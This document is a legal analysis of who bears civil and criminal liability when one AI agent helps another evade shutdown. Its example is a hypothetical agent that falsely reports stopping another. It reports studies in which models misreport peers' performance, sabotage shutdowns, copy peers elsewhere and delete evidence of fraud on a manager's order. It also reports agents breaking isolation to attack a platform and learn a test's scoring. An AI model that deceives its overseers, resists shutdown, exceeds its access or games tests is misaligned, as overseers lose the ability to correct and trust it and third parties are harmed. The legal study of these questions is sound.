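# Legal liability when one AI agent helps another evade shutdown or control

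## The parties, the facts and an example case

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools to search the web, write and run code, or hand part of a job to another AI agent. Companies have begun to run several AI agents together, and some assign one to supervise or grade another, according to *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) in *Fortune*. The supervising agent may leave the other one running, or help it avoid monitoring, against an authorised person's orders. If the other agent then causes damage, the victim will want compensation, and a prosecutor may want to know whether anyone committed a crime. Software has no money and cannot be imprisoned, so both will look to the companies and people behind the two agents.

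Whittaker notes in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* that very few cases about AI liability of any kind have reached the courts. Lawyers therefore work from older law on computer crime, helping a wrongdoer, employers and their staff, negligence and defective products.

### Developers, deployers and operators

The developer is the company that trains the model or builds the AI agent. The deployer is the business that puts the agent into service. The operator is the person or team that instructs and supervises the agent while it runs, often the deployer's staff, though it can be a contractor. The helping agent is the AI agent that helps another escape shutdown or control, and the helped agent is the one that escapes.

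One company can hold several of these roles. If a software firm trains a model, builds an AI agent on it and has its own engineers run the agent, the firm is both developer and deployer, and it employs the operator. Two companies can also hold the same role. If a bank builds an AI agent on a model it has licensed, the bank and the model's maker are both developers. The EU AI Act's *Recital 83* allows for a company to act in more than one role at the same time, and such a company must meet the duties of each.

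The nearest European term to "developer" is "provider". The definition quoted alongside the EU AI Act's *Recital 84* covers a person or body that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A "deployer", as the law firm Freshfields explains, uses an AI system under its own authority and for professional purposes, so a private user at home is not one. "Operator" is the term most likely to mislead, because engineers would use it for the people at the controls, while the European Commission's *Article 3* text uses it for whole companies, including providers, deployers, importers and distributors.

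In the older, legal sense, an agent is a person who acts for another, the principal, and under the principal's control. Mukherjee and Chang (2026) point out in *Operational Agency* that this relationship needs consent and a shared understanding between two legal persons. An AI agent can therefore book flights or manage servers for a company without being its legal agent.

### Why nobody can sue or prosecute an AI agent

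In a civil case, the injured party sues, usually for money, and must show that its account is more likely true than not. In a criminal case, the state seeks punishment and must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. The same event can lead to both, but an AI system cannot be the defendant in either.

In civil law, an AI agent cannot itself be held liable because it lacks legal personality, the capacity to hold rights and bear duties. Humans have it, and so do companies, which can own property, sign contracts and answer for harm, as *Can AI be conscious in Ohio?* explains. The law treats software as property. Mukherjee and Chang compare it to an animal, whose owner or keeper can be sued when it injures someone. They also cite a federal appeals court that explained in 1984 why the distributor was the defendant by remarking that "robots cannot be sued, but they can cause devastating damage". English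 law takes the same position. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led body that publishes statements on how English law applies to new technology, issued one on AI harms in July 2026. According to Whittaker's summary, it starts from the premise that AI is not a legal person.

Several American states have passed laws denying legal personhood to AI. Idaho did so in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). Tennessee followed in April 2026 with an act that excludes artificial intelligence, software and any type of machine from the meaning of "person" in the state's code, according to the legislative tracker FastDemocracy. Legislators' simplest motive, in The Regulatory Review's account, is to stop companies from shifting liability onto their software. These laws probably change little for a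 victim, who could not have sued the software anyway. The post *Can AI be conscious in Ohio?* similarly argues that existing law can already hold several parties responsible, and that a ban on AI personhood does not decide which of them should pay. Some scholars would instead give AI agents a limited legal status.

Criminal law adds a second obstacle, because most serious crimes require mens rea, a guilty state of mind such as intent or knowledge. The main federal hacking statute punishes whoever "intentionally accesses a computer without authorization". Software can carry out the access, but Mukherjee and Chang argue that a non-sentient system cannot form the intent. A company has no mind either, but American courts have accepted since 1909 that it can commit a crime. They attribute to it the acts and intent of the people who work for it, so this approach still requires a guilty human.

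An Uber self-driving test car killed someone in 2018. Prosecutors found no basis for charging the company but charged the safety driver, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Mukherjee and Chang use the case to warn that liability may fall on the nearest human, however little control that person had over the machine. The operator of an AI agent is in much the same position as the safety driver.

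Lawyers also distinguish primary from secondary liability. A person is primarily liable for their own wrong, and secondarily liable for someone else's wrong because they helped, encouraged or controlled the wrongdoer. The law cannot treat the helped agent as the culprit or the helping agent as its accomplice. This also complicates claims against the companies, because secondary liability normally requires somebody who is primarily liable. *New tech, old law part 2*, by the law firm Shoosmiths, concludes that under English law an organisation generally cannot be vicariously liable for an AI tool, since the tool could never be primarily liable. A claimant therefore has to find a wrong that a person or company committed.

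Commentators disagree about how often that search will fail. Mukherjee and Chang describe an "accountability chasm", in which each company argues that it could not have foreseen or intended the harm because the AI agent acted independently. Whittaker reports that the UK taskforce thinks English law already has the tools it needs. The two views differ partly because the taskforce considered only harm that nobody caused deliberately, so it did not have to look for criminal intent. The rest of the disagreement is about foreseeability, meaning whether a sensible developer or deployer ought to have expected an AI agent to behave in this way.

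### Evidence that AI agents help one another

Research published in 2026 makes it harder for defendants to claim they were surprised. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, Potter and colleagues (2026) tested eight leading models of the time: OpenAI's GPT 5.2, the Flash and Pro versions of Google's Gemini 3, the Haiku and Opus versions of Anthropic's Claude 4.5, and three Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek V3.1, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 4.7. Each received tasks that would lead to another model's shutdown if done faithfully. Nobody told the models to protect the other one, yet all eight did so in some runs, by misreporting its performance, interfering with the shutdown or copying it elsewhere. The researchers call this peer-preservation. Its rate reached 99% in some settings and rose when the models had a record of working well together. Kahn reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 refused openly where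 others acted covertly. This difference matters a lot for liability because an operator who receives a refusal knows that the shutdown has not happened.

These were simulations, most of them set in a fictional company, and the researchers do not know what causes the behaviour. *Peer-Preservation in LLMs*, a replication on five of the models, confirmed the direction of the effect but not its size. Its figures for Gemini 3 Flash differed from the original by more than 20 percentage points. It also found that models protected a human colleague from dismissal about as much as they protected an AI peer from shutdown, which is evidence against explaining the behaviour as loyalty among machines. When Kimi K2.5 misbehaved, its written reasoning almost always included an acknowledgement of the conflict with its instructions and a justification. The law does not treat this reasoning as anyone's knowledge,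 although a juror could easily read it as knowledge and intent. It may still show what a developer could have learned by reading its own logs.

The best-known real event happened in July 2026, when some AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two staff of the evaluation organisation METR and one from Redwood Research, reports that about 1,200 agents communicated with one another although OpenAI had meant to isolate them, and that about 700 of these joined the attack. The counts are approximate because the investigators had six days on site and relied heavily on AI tools to read the records. The agents' main aim seems to have been to learn how the test's automatic scoring worked, though their reasoning also showed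 a general inclination to help their "peers". California has since sued OpenAI over the attack. The incident shows AI agents cooperating outside their limits on a large scale, but it does not show one rescuing another from shutdown, because their object was to beat a test. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler also stressed, in an August 2026 alert to companies' lawyers, that the incident did not arise in ordinary commercial use.

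### The example case

No public dispute yet combines a stop order, a helping agent and an injured outsider, so an invented one has to serve.

Firm P hosts servers and runs an AI agent, A, to manage them. Developer X built A. Firm Q runs its own AI agent, B, on P's servers, and developer Y built B. Q gives the order to stop B. P passes it to A, which reports success but leaves B running. Over the next three days, B causes an outsider, V, to lose $10 million. No human at any of the four companies intended this.

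P deploys A, and Q deploys B. P and Q each employ an operator. V has no dealings with any of them.

The facts include no reason for A's conduct, and a real case might not yield a reliable one. In *SurvAIval* (2026), a series of simulated tests of self-preservation, the AI agent gave its own fate as a reason in 37% of the episodes where it resisted, its task in 30%, and the interests of other people in 19%. The researchers caution that such statements do not establish an AI agent's actual motives. Resistance also varied with the circumstances. A coding agent told to uninstall itself and delete its memory resisted in 10% of runs, but in 54% when the memory also held the only copy of a free clinic's notes. A may have been protecting B, guarding a customer's data, or simply misreading a status message, but V's loss is the same in each case.

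Changing one fact at a time makes different law relevant. In the same-developer variant, X and Y are one company, which made both systems, had the chance to test them together, and cannot blame a rival's product. In the official-order variant, a regulator or a court orders the stop instead of Q. Failing to carry out a customer's instruction is ordinarily a contract matter, but defying a public authority can be a crime if someone did it with the necessary state of mind. In the ignored-alert variant, an alert during the three days shows P's staff that B is still active. They do nothing, so the case now includes people who were warned and could have acted.

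### Whose loss, and what kind

Q also has losses. It may owe P for three more days of server time, have corrupted data to repair, and face complaints from its customers. But Q has a contract with P and very likely one with Y. Whittaker reports the UK taskforce's view that contract will generally be the main basis for allocating loss within an AI supply chain, and that the parties are free to limit what they owe. Q's recovery may therefore depend on whether its contracts, made long before A's false report, include a particular clause.

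V signed no contract, so V's claim will have to rest on negligence or some other duty that the law imposes on everyone. Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms* observes that negligence often decides who bears a loss where no contract does. V also starts with almost no evidence, because the companies V wants to sue hold the interaction logs, which record the instructions, messages and actions that passed between people and AI agents. Lowenstein Sandler saw the same difficulty in the summer's incidents, where the record was scattered among parties with differing interests in how to interpret it.

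B could also run for three days against orders and, by luck, harm nobody. Q could still complain that P broke its contract, but V would have nothing to claim, because compensation generally requires damage. The danger to the public would be just as great as if B had caused harm. Outsiders may not even learn that they were at risk. Lowenstein Sandler recounts that Anthropic told three organisations in July 2026 that its models had reached their systems during tests, the first of them in April, and none had noticed. Only a regulator or a prosecutor is likely to pursue a case like that, and only if some rule makes the dangerous conduct itself unlawful.

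If V does have a loss, a court must decide what the wrong was, who is liable for it, and in what shares. If an employee of P had made A's report, V's lawyers could begin with the employee's lie. Because an AI agent made it, they have to look for the wrong in what people did or failed to do: how X trained and tested A, whether P checked A's reports, whether Q confirmed that B had stopped, and how Y built B. Each of these would involve a different defendant, and more than one may be liable. In that case, the court would have to either make one company pay the whole $10 million and recover the others' shares from them, or leave V to collect from each company separately, at the risk that one of them cannot pay.

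## Computer crime and obstruction of justice

Ignoring a private company's shutdown order, such as Q's order to stop B, is not in itself a crime. A human technician who ignored such an order and falsely reported following it would normally face dismissal and perhaps a lawsuit. To charge someone over the three extra days B ran, a prosecutor would need to identify a statute that someone violated. The obvious candidates are the laws against breaking into computers and obstructing justice.

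### The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal hacking statute, defines several crimes and also lets victims sue. In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (August 2026), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, set out what a claimant must prove under the provision on obtaining information. The claimant must show that the defendant intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation or beyond what was authorised, that the defendant thereby obtained information from a "protected computer", and that the loss reached at least $5,000 within a year. A prosecutor can charge the basic offence without proving the loss.

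The "protected computer" element is easy to satisfy. The term includes any computer used in or affecting interstate or foreign commerce or communication, which covers P's servers and almost certainly V's systems.

The case against A's conduct fails on authorisation, because P put A in charge of the servers and so gave it permission to access them. *Tool or Intruder* (2026), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, explains the Supreme Court's ruling on this point in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). The Court held that people exceed their authorised access when they take information from off-limits parts of a computer, such as restricted files or databases, but not when they use permitted access for an improper purpose. A's false status report is at most a misuse of permitted access.

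B's position is less clear. B had permission to run on P's servers until the stop order. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the Ninth Circuit held a company liable because it kept causing messages to be sent on Facebook after a cease-and-desist letter, so an order to stop can make lawful access unlawful. But Power Ventures had read the letter and carried on, whereas Q wanted its software off P's servers. To treat Q as the intruder, a court would have to find that Q intentionally accessed the servers through a program it had ordered P to switch off.

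The example leaves open how V lost the money, so B may also have entered V's computers. If B broke in and took information, every element except intent is probably present. If B placed ruinous orders in a market or sent V false data, it may not have accessed any of V's computers, in which case the provision would not apply, regardless of intent.

Even after a break-in, V might not be able to count the whole $10 million as loss. In *Van Buren*, the Supreme Court linked the Act's definition of "loss" to technological harm, such as corrupted files. The Ninth Circuit declined in the Amazon case to say how far the term reaches. The trial judge in that case had counted the hours Amazon's employees spent building tools to block an AI agent. V could claim similar costs and would easily pass the $5,000 minimum, but might have to recover lost business through a different legal claim.

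### Amazon v. Perplexity

Intent and access both require a person, and Amazon's case against Perplexity was the first in which an appeals court had to decide who that person is when an AI agent acts. Perplexity, an AI company, makes a web browser with an optional AI agent that can shop for the user. Amazon had told Perplexity to keep its AI products out of the Amazon store, and sued in November 2025 after Perplexity launched the browser anyway. A trial judge ordered Perplexity to stop while the case went on. On 4 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit lifted that order because it found that Amazon was unlikely to win.

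The CFAA punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a protected computer. The court read "whoever" to mean a person and treated the AI agent, however advanced, as a tool. Perplexity's servers received screenshots and sent back instructions, but only the user's browser communicated with Amazon's servers, so the court concluded that the user, not Perplexity, had accessed them. The court also relied on the rule of lenity, under which judges read an ambiguous criminal statute in the defendant's favour. It worried that Amazon's interpretation could make it a crime for ordinary people to let an AI agent do their shopping.

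In the example, the same method may not identify a defendant. Perplexity's users had asked the AI agent to shop on Amazon, but no one asked A to leave B running, and Q had asked for the opposite. If a tool cannot be "whoever", and no person was using the tool for the access in question, there is no defendant under the statute.

A prosecutor would reply that the court confined itself to the facts before it and left open whether a company might control an AI agent so closely that the company itself gains entry. Ropes & Gray advise that the outcome depended on how Perplexity had built its product, and that an agent communicating directly with a third party's servers might produce a different result. B runs on P's servers, with no user's browser between it and V, so the strongest fact in Perplexity's favor is absent here. Its absence would help to show that Q accessed V's computers through B,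 but not that Q meant to. The court also said that it was not deciding whether Perplexity could escape other claims, including negligence, so the ruling does not bar V's civil case.

### How lawyers read the summer's break-ins

When AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic entered other companies' systems in 2026, lawyers had to apply the CFAA to real companies. Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), three lawyers at Ballard Spahr, argued in *AI Gone Rogue* for liability under a different provision of the Act, § 1030(a)(5)(B), which covers a person who "recklessly causes damage". Recklessness means consciously ignoring a known risk, and it is easier to prove than intent. They argued that a company could be reckless if it switches off a capable model's safeguards, sets it to finding security flaws and leaves it a route to the internet.

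The difficulty is that the provision requires intentional access, even though recklessness is enough for the damage. It applies to someone who "intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorization" and recklessly causes damage as a result. The two cited precedents do not remove this problem, because both involved intended access with misjudged effects. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), an appeals court upheld the conviction of a man who released a self-copying program meant to enter other people's computers. It spread through university, government and military computers without further direction from him. In *Bowen v. Porsche* (2021), the carmaker meant to reach customers' cars with a remote software update, which had unintended effects on them. OpenAI, by its own account, meant to keep its models away from the internet.

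*OpenAI's New Model Hacked A Website On Its Own*, an article on the legal news site Above the Law, took the other side. It found every element of a CFAA offence in OpenAI's description of what the models did, but thought that the company and its staff had "a very good case that they are not criminally responsible". It argued that removing safeguards is the normal way to test a model's hacking ability, much as a carmaker takes the brakes off for a crash test, and that OpenAI had tried to contain the models. This seems the better reading of the statute as it stands. It is less reassuring than it may look, though, because the article also notes that prosecutors have used the CFAA on much weaker facts, as when they brought 13 felony counts against Aaron Swartz for downloading academic articles in bulk.

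No court had decided the point when these lawyers wrote, and Hugging Face may never bring a case. Its chief executive said he had no plans to sue, according to the Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue*. CyberScoop's *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (2026) reports that by October lawmakers and legal experts were debating whether to rely on the CFAA, consumer-protection rules or a new federal law.

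A prosecutor would have a weaker case in the example than in the break-ins. P had assigned A routine server management, nobody had removed safeguards from A or B, and neither was taking a hacking test.

A presidential order signed shortly before the break-ins has made prosecutions more likely but no easier to win. Section 4 of Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs the Attorney General to prioritize enforcing the CFAA and other criminal statutes when someone uses AI to break into or damage a computer. One of its examples is "employing AI agents" to obtain data unlawfully for a later criminal or unlawful use. A president can tell prosecutors which cases to bring first but cannot remove an element from a crime, so Cohen and colleagues overstate the order's effect when they suggest that companies may now face exposure "that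 did not exist just a few months ago". The order's wording also fits a person who sets out to break in using AI, whereas P employed A to run servers and Q employed B in its own business.

### The Computer Misuse Act in the United Kingdom

English law presents the same obstacle. Section 1 of the Computer Misuse Act 1990 requires intent to secure unauthorised access, and the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026) doubts that OpenAI's conduct would meet that requirement. The firm sees a possible gap in the Act, which does not clearly make it an offence to carelessly or recklessly release a system that can cause real harm. Section 3 covers recklessness about impairing a computer, but the accused must still know that the act was unauthorised. In the example, P's staff believed that A had stopped B, so they knew of no unauthorised act.

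Mishcon de Reya add that the next company in OpenAI's position will find it harder to claim it could not have foreseen the result. Foreseeability matters a great deal in negligence but much less in a prosecution under section 1, because a person can foresee a risk without intending it to happen.

### Obstruction of justice and contempt of court

Obstruction laws protect official business, so they can apply only when a public body is involved. Three federal statutes and the courts' power to punish contempt come closest to covering the example.

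| Law | Proceeding or order required | Act | Mental state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 U.S.C. § 1505 | A proceeding already pending before a federal agency, or an inquiry by Congress or one of its committees | Obstructing or impeding it | "Corruptly", meaning with an improper purpose, unless the person used threats or force |
| 18 U.S.C. § 1512(c) | An official proceeding before a federal court, grand jury or agency, or before Congress; it may still lie in the future | Destroying, altering or hiding evidence, or otherwise impairing it | "Corruptly", with a particular proceeding in view |
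| 18 U.S.C. § 1519 | Any matter within a federal agency's jurisdiction, including one that the person only expects | Destroying, altering, hiding or falsifying a record | Knowingly, and with intent to obstruct |
| Criminal contempt | A clear court order | Disobeying it | Wilfully |
| Civil contempt | A clear court order | Failing to comply with it | None |

When Q gives the order, none of the five meets the requirement in the first column, because Q is a private company, its instruction is not a court order, and no agency has opened or is about to open an investigation. A's false report deceives P and Q, but it does not obstruct any official matter.

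The analysis changes in the official-order variant, where a federal regulator has opened a proceeding about B and orders B's shutdown as part of it. B's continued running impedes a pending proceeding, which is the act that § 1505 describes. P's assurance to the regulator that B has stopped is also the kind of act covered, because the statutory definition of "corruptly" for that section includes making a misleading statement. But P's staff believed the assurance when they gave it, so they lacked the improper purpose that "corruptly" requires.

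Section 1512(c) is a worse fit because the Supreme Court has read it narrowly. Its first part forbids tampering with records and objects, and its second part punishes anyone who corruptly "otherwise obstructs, influences, or impedes any official proceeding". Prosecutors charged Joseph Fischer under the second part for his alleged role in the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021. The Congressional Research Service's *Fischer v. United States* (2024) recounts that the Court decided by six votes to three that this part covers only conduct that impairs, or tries to impair, the availability or integrity of things used as evidence. Congress had passed the provision after the energy company Enron collapsed and its auditor destroyed documents, and the majority did not think Congress had meant to create a general crime of obstruction.

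Before *Fischer*, a prosecutor could have argued that keeping an AI system running after it was ordered to shut down "otherwise impedes" the proceeding against it. Now the prosecutor has to show that someone damaged, hid or faked evidence. Keeping B running does none of these things, but A's false report might count if it reached the regulator as proof that B had been shut down. The accused must also have acted corruptly, which one appeals court has described as acting with "consciousness of wrongdoing", and must have known that the act was likely to affect a particular proceeding.

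The statute that most closely matches A's report is § 1519 of the U.S. Code, *Destruction, alteration, or falsification of records in Federal investigations and bankruptcy* (2011). It applies to anyone who knowingly "makes a false entry in any record" with intent to obstruct the investigation or "proper administration" of a federal matter. A log entry recording a shutdown that never happened is such an entry. The Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction, *19.4 Obstruction of Justice*, divides the offence into two elements, a knowing act on a record and an intent to obstruct. A human at P would have to satisfy both elements, and none does.

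A prosecutor might try to prove knowledge through deliberate ignorance, a doctrine that treats people as knowing a fact if they were aware it was highly probable and chose not to find out. The published research on peer-preservation would probably not be enough on its own. P's staff could learn from it that AI agents sometimes misreport a shutdown, but not that this report was probably false. The argument would be much stronger if A had already misreported two shutdowns that month and the staff had stopped checking to avoid learning of a third.

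These three statutes cover only federal matters. If a state regulator orders the shutdown, a prosecutor has to rely on that state's obstruction laws.

Contempt requires a court order, so a regulator without contempt powers would have to ask a court to enforce its command. Criminal contempt also requires wilful disobedience, which again requires a guilty human. The Supreme Court held in *McComb v. Jacksonville Paper Co.* (1949) that a lack of wilfulness does not excuse civil contempt, because its purpose is to enforce the order or compensate the party that obtained it. A federal injunction binds the party it names, that party's employees, and others who knowingly act together with them. If a court ordered Q to stop B, Q could therefore be in civil contempt after three days of B's activity even though everyone at Q had acted in good faith.

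Q could argue in its defence that the order was unclear, or that it took every reasonable step to comply, which some courts accept. The question would then be whether it was reasonable for Q to accept A's report without checking it. Any compensation would normally go to the party that won the order, so V would benefit only if V had asked for the order.

A lawsuit filed against OpenAI in September 2026 asks a court to order the company to stop its AI agents from hacking again (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). OpenAI calls the claim meritless. If a court granted such an order and the agents violated it, the company could face civil contempt without proof of its intent.

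### When staff find out and hide it

Once somebody at P learns that B is still running, a human is knowingly involved. In the ignored-alert variant, if the only shutdown order is Q's private one, doing nothing is still unlikely to be a crime, though it will badly damage P's position in a civil case. If a court has ordered the shutdown and the staff know it, leaving B on can become wilful disobedience, and therefore criminal contempt.

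Keeping quiet is harder to prosecute under the records statutes. Arber (2016), in *Obstruction of Justice in the Digital Age*, reads both § 1512(c) and § 1519 as requiring active obstruction. Courts are not unanimous about omissions, however, and one appeals court treated a report as false because an officer had left out his use of a restraint hold. An incident report to a regulator that described the shutdown order but left out the alert might be treated as false for the same reason.

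If the staff edit the logs or delete the alert to mislead a federal investigation, the case under § 1519 is straightforward, because they have knowingly altered a record for a reason the law forbids. The investigation need not have started, and they need not know that the matter is federal. Under the Ninth Circuit's instruction, obstruction need not be their only or main aim, so it is no defence that they also wanted to save the company embarrassment. The maximum sentence is 20 years.

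The deletion must succeed, however. In one case the prosecution failed to prove that a man who meant to delete emails had done so, and the court held that moving them to a "deleted items" folder did not conceal them. Section 1512(c) covers attempts, but it requires an official proceeding, not just an investigation.

A cover-up can therefore be a serious crime under the records offences even if the event it hides was not a crime. Being an accessory after the fact, by contrast, requires an earlier offence by someone else. Whether P is guilty as well as its employees depends on the rules for attributing intent to a company.

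Staff could also tell an AI agent to delete evidence. *I must delete the evidence* (Rivasseau, 2026) tested how readily models would obey. Each model played an agent that monitored staff messages at a fictional cryptocurrency firm and could delete them. It was told to obey the chief executive and protect the firm's profits. The messages showed that an employee had found evidence of fraud, planned to tell the federal authorities and then been violently harmed, apparently by the chief executive. The chief executive asked for the employee's messages to disappear.

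Rivasseau ran the scenario ten times on each of 16 models in January 2026 and classified the 160 responses by hand. In 105 of them the model deleted the evidence, and in 85 of those its written reasoning discussed the fraud or the violence before the deletion. Seven models deleted the evidence in every run, and four never did: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4, o3 and GPT 5.2. GPT 5.2 tried to get help for the employee in all ten runs, while GPT 4.1, an older model from the same company, deleted the evidence in all ten.

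The figures come from a single scenario with strong instructions to obey, and developers have since released newer models. Good conduct in this test also doesn't predict good conduct in others. GPT 5.2 was among the models that sometimes protected a peer from shutdown in the experiments by Potter and colleagues. Still, the result shows that a dishonest manager may not need a human accomplice. This is also the easy case for a prosecutor, because the chief executive had the intent and used software as a tool to carry it out.

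The case would be much harder if A deleted logs on its own initiative to hide what it had done for B. Arber proposed that manual deletion that leaves data unusable should count as obstruction, but automatic deletion should not. He had in mind a person at a keyboard and a routine process, and an AI agent that decides to erase a log is neither. The case can probably be resolved on the mental element anyway. If no human wanted the log gone, nobody has committed the offence, but anyone who gave A access to the logs hoping it would erase them very likely has.

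### Lost records in civil cases

An innocent deletion may damage V's civil claim just as much as a deliberate one. American courts require a party to preserve relevant records once it reasonably expects litigation. P probably reaches that point when it learns that B kept running and that V has lost money. If P's system erased some logs on its usual schedule before then, P has probably breached no duty, but P must suspend the schedule once the duty begins.

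Losey's *When AI Agents Go Rogue, the Logs Become Evidence* describes what to save for an investigation into this kind of incident, including the raw logs, the model versions, the permissions in force, the messages between AI agents, the alerts and the decisions people made in response. There can be a vast number of records, and OpenAI says its own investigation has involved more than seven billion logs. The records can also be misleading. Some of the AI agents in the Hugging Face incident noted that the name on a message did not prove which of them had posted it. In the example, the interaction logs are spread across P and Q and perhaps X and Y, so V's lawyers should write to all four companies at once.

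After the break-in, fifteen states also sent OpenAI a joint letter demanding that it preserve all potentially relevant documents, data and communications, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Kanchwala reports in *OpenAI Under Investigation Over Hugging Face Hack Tied To Cybersecurity Test* that Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena. In the letter, the states also told OpenAI to stop the testing that had led to the breach until it could show that such tests were safe. Ignoring the letter would not be contempt, because it is not a court order, but a company that has received such a letter can hardly claim later that it did not expect litigation.

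Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 37(e) governs the loss of electronic records in federal civil cases. It applies when a party had a duty to preserve the records but lost them by failing to take reasonable steps, and no other evidence can replace them. If the loss harms the other side, the judge may order measures necessary to cure that harm, such as letting the other side tell the jury about the missing records. The judge may tell jurors to presume that the records were unfavourable to the party that lost them, or decide the whole case against that party, only after finding that it intended to deprive its opponent of the information.

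Suppose that after V's lawyers have written to P, A erases the logs of those three days. P would struggle to show that it took reasonable steps if it had left the records with the AI agent that filed the false report. V could then ask for measures to cure the harm. To obtain the presumption, V would have to prove that someone at P wanted the logs erased, and the logs may have been the only evidence of that.

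## Aiding and abetting when neither system is a legal person

Even if nobody at the four companies committed a computer crime or an obstruction offence, a prosecutor might ask whether anyone is guilty of helping. A's conduct looks like help. If two employees had done what A and B did, the one who covered for the other could face charges as an accomplice.

### What makes someone an accomplice

Under 18 U.S.C. § 2(a), a person who "aids, abets, counsels, commands, induces or procures" a federal crime faces the same punishment as the person who commits it. The prosecutor must prove that someone else (the principal offender) committed the crime, that the accused did something to help, and that the accused intended the crime to succeed.

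*Rosemond v. United States* (2014) is the leading case on the act and intent required for aiding and abetting. As Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?* notes, the Supreme Court required "an affirmative act in furtherance of that offense" and an intent to facilitate it. One of the sellers in a marijuana deal had fired a gun, and prosecutors charged Justus Rosemond with aiding the use of a gun in a drug crime, whether he or someone else had fired it. The Court held that taking part in the sale was enough of an act, because a person can aid a crime by helping with only one part of it. But the intent had to cover the whole crime, so Rosemond was guilty only if he had known about the gun early enough to walk away.

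State law is similar. Section 2.06 of the Model Penal Code, a template many states have drawn on, requires an accomplice to act with the purpose of promoting or facilitating the offence. English law also sets a low threshold for help and a high one for intent. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) cites an appeal court's remark that a man who answers "oh goody" on hearing of a plan to kill his wife has given enough encouragement. But an accessory must intend to assist or encourage, and must know the essential facts that make the act a crime.

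Prosecutors can convict a helper without first convicting the principal offender. In *Standefer v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court upheld a helper's conviction although a jury had acquitted the official he helped on some of the same counts. But prosecutors must prove that somebody committed the offence, and in the example they cannot, because B had no mens rea even if it broke into V's systems. There was therefore no offence for A to aid, and A could not have formed the intent to aid one either. *Modes of Liability for AI-Enabled Crimes in International Criminal Law* (Coco, 2026) reaches the same result for war crimes and other atrocities, concluding that if a fully autonomous system did everything, there is no crime for a human to have assisted.

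In 2023, an English court sentenced Jaswant Singh Chail, who had entered the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow, meaning to kill the Queen, after a chatbot told him "yes, you can do it". Krook thinks a human who had written such messages would probably have been guilty as an accessory, but the court sentenced Chail alone. That case had a principal offender but no accomplice, whereas the example has neither, because neither system is a legal person.

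Under 18 U.S.C. § 3, an accessory after the fact is someone who knows of a federal offence and helps the offender in order to hinder or prevent arrest, trial or punishment. The maximum prison term is generally half the offender's. Hiding a system from the people trying to stop it resembles hiding a fugitive, but section 3 does not fit A's help to B because B is not an offender, nobody could arrest or try it, and switching off software is not legally a punishment. Section 3 could still apply to the humans. If someone at Q had used B to steal from V, and a colleague at P found out afterwards and hid B's records to protect that person, the colleague could be an accessory after the fact.

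### Innocent agents

Criminal law has long held people responsible for crimes they commit through somebody blameless. Krook retells an old English case in which a man named Saunders gave his wife a poisoned apple and she, not knowing about the poison, gave it to their child, who died. Saunders was guilty of murder and his wife was not. Lawyers call a person in the wife's position an innocent agent and treat the person who set the act in motion as the principal offender.

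Mukherjee and Chang describe an AI system as the "quintessential" innocent agent, since it can act but cannot be guilty. The wording of the American rules makes this easier to argue in federal court than in some states. Section 2(b) of the federal statute applies to whoever "willfully causes an act to be done" that would be a crime if that person did it directly, and it does not require the intermediary to be human. The Model Penal Code covers causing "an innocent or irresponsible person" to act, and an AI agent is not a person. Coco would avoid this difficulty by treating the AI system as an instrument rather than an intermediary, so that the human behind it commits the crime directly, as someone does by pulling a trigger. Coco accepts that the human is a perpetrator on either view.

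What matters far more is whether there is a guilty human, and at which company.

| Guilty human | What that person did | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Someone at P | Told A to keep B alive so that B would go on breaking into V's systems | Guilty as principal offender, with A and B as instruments |
| Someone at Q | Set B to break into V's systems without telling P | Guilty as principal offender; nobody at P is an accomplice, because nobody there meant to help |
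| One person at each company, working together | Q's employee set B on V, and P's employee told A to protect B | One principal offender and one accomplice, and probably a conspiracy |
| Nobody | Nothing with criminal intent | No principal offender and no accomplice |

If someone at Q committed a crime, A's help prolonged it, but that does not make anyone at P an accomplice, because P's staff had no guilty state of mind to combine with A's act.

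Ignoring Q's private order is not an offence, so whether an operator at P commits a crime by telling A to keep B running depends on the operator's purpose. If the operator knew nothing of the harm to V and wanted to spare a customer an outage, there is probably no crime. If the aim was to keep billing Q for a system that P had falsely reported as stopped, the charge could be wire fraud, the federal offence of cheating people out of money by electronic communication. If a federal regulator had ordered the shutdown, an operator who told A to log a false shutdown to mislead the regulator would be guilty of falsifying a record, even though A made the entry.

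Cases involving vague instructions are harder. Krook imagines a user who tells an AI agent to "make me lots of money", and the agent sets up an illegal pyramid scheme. The user is not guilty because they did not intend a crime. An operator who told A to keep every customer's system online, whatever happened, would be in the same position. The operator's defence would weaken if A had already misreported shutdowns under that instruction, because the choice to keep the wording vague might then look like deliberate ignorance.

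B could also go further than a guilty operator wanted, for example by emptying V's accounts when the plan was only to copy a customer list. Krook suggests that the operator would be liable for a larger crime of the same kind if they had foreseen it as possible, citing *Chan Wing-siu* (1985). The UK Supreme Court rejected that rule in *R v Jogee* (2016), holding that foresight is evidence of intent but not a substitute for it. *Rosemond* supports the same conclusion in the United States. The operator would be guilty of the copying, but the prosecutor would have to prove more than foresight to convict them of the theft.

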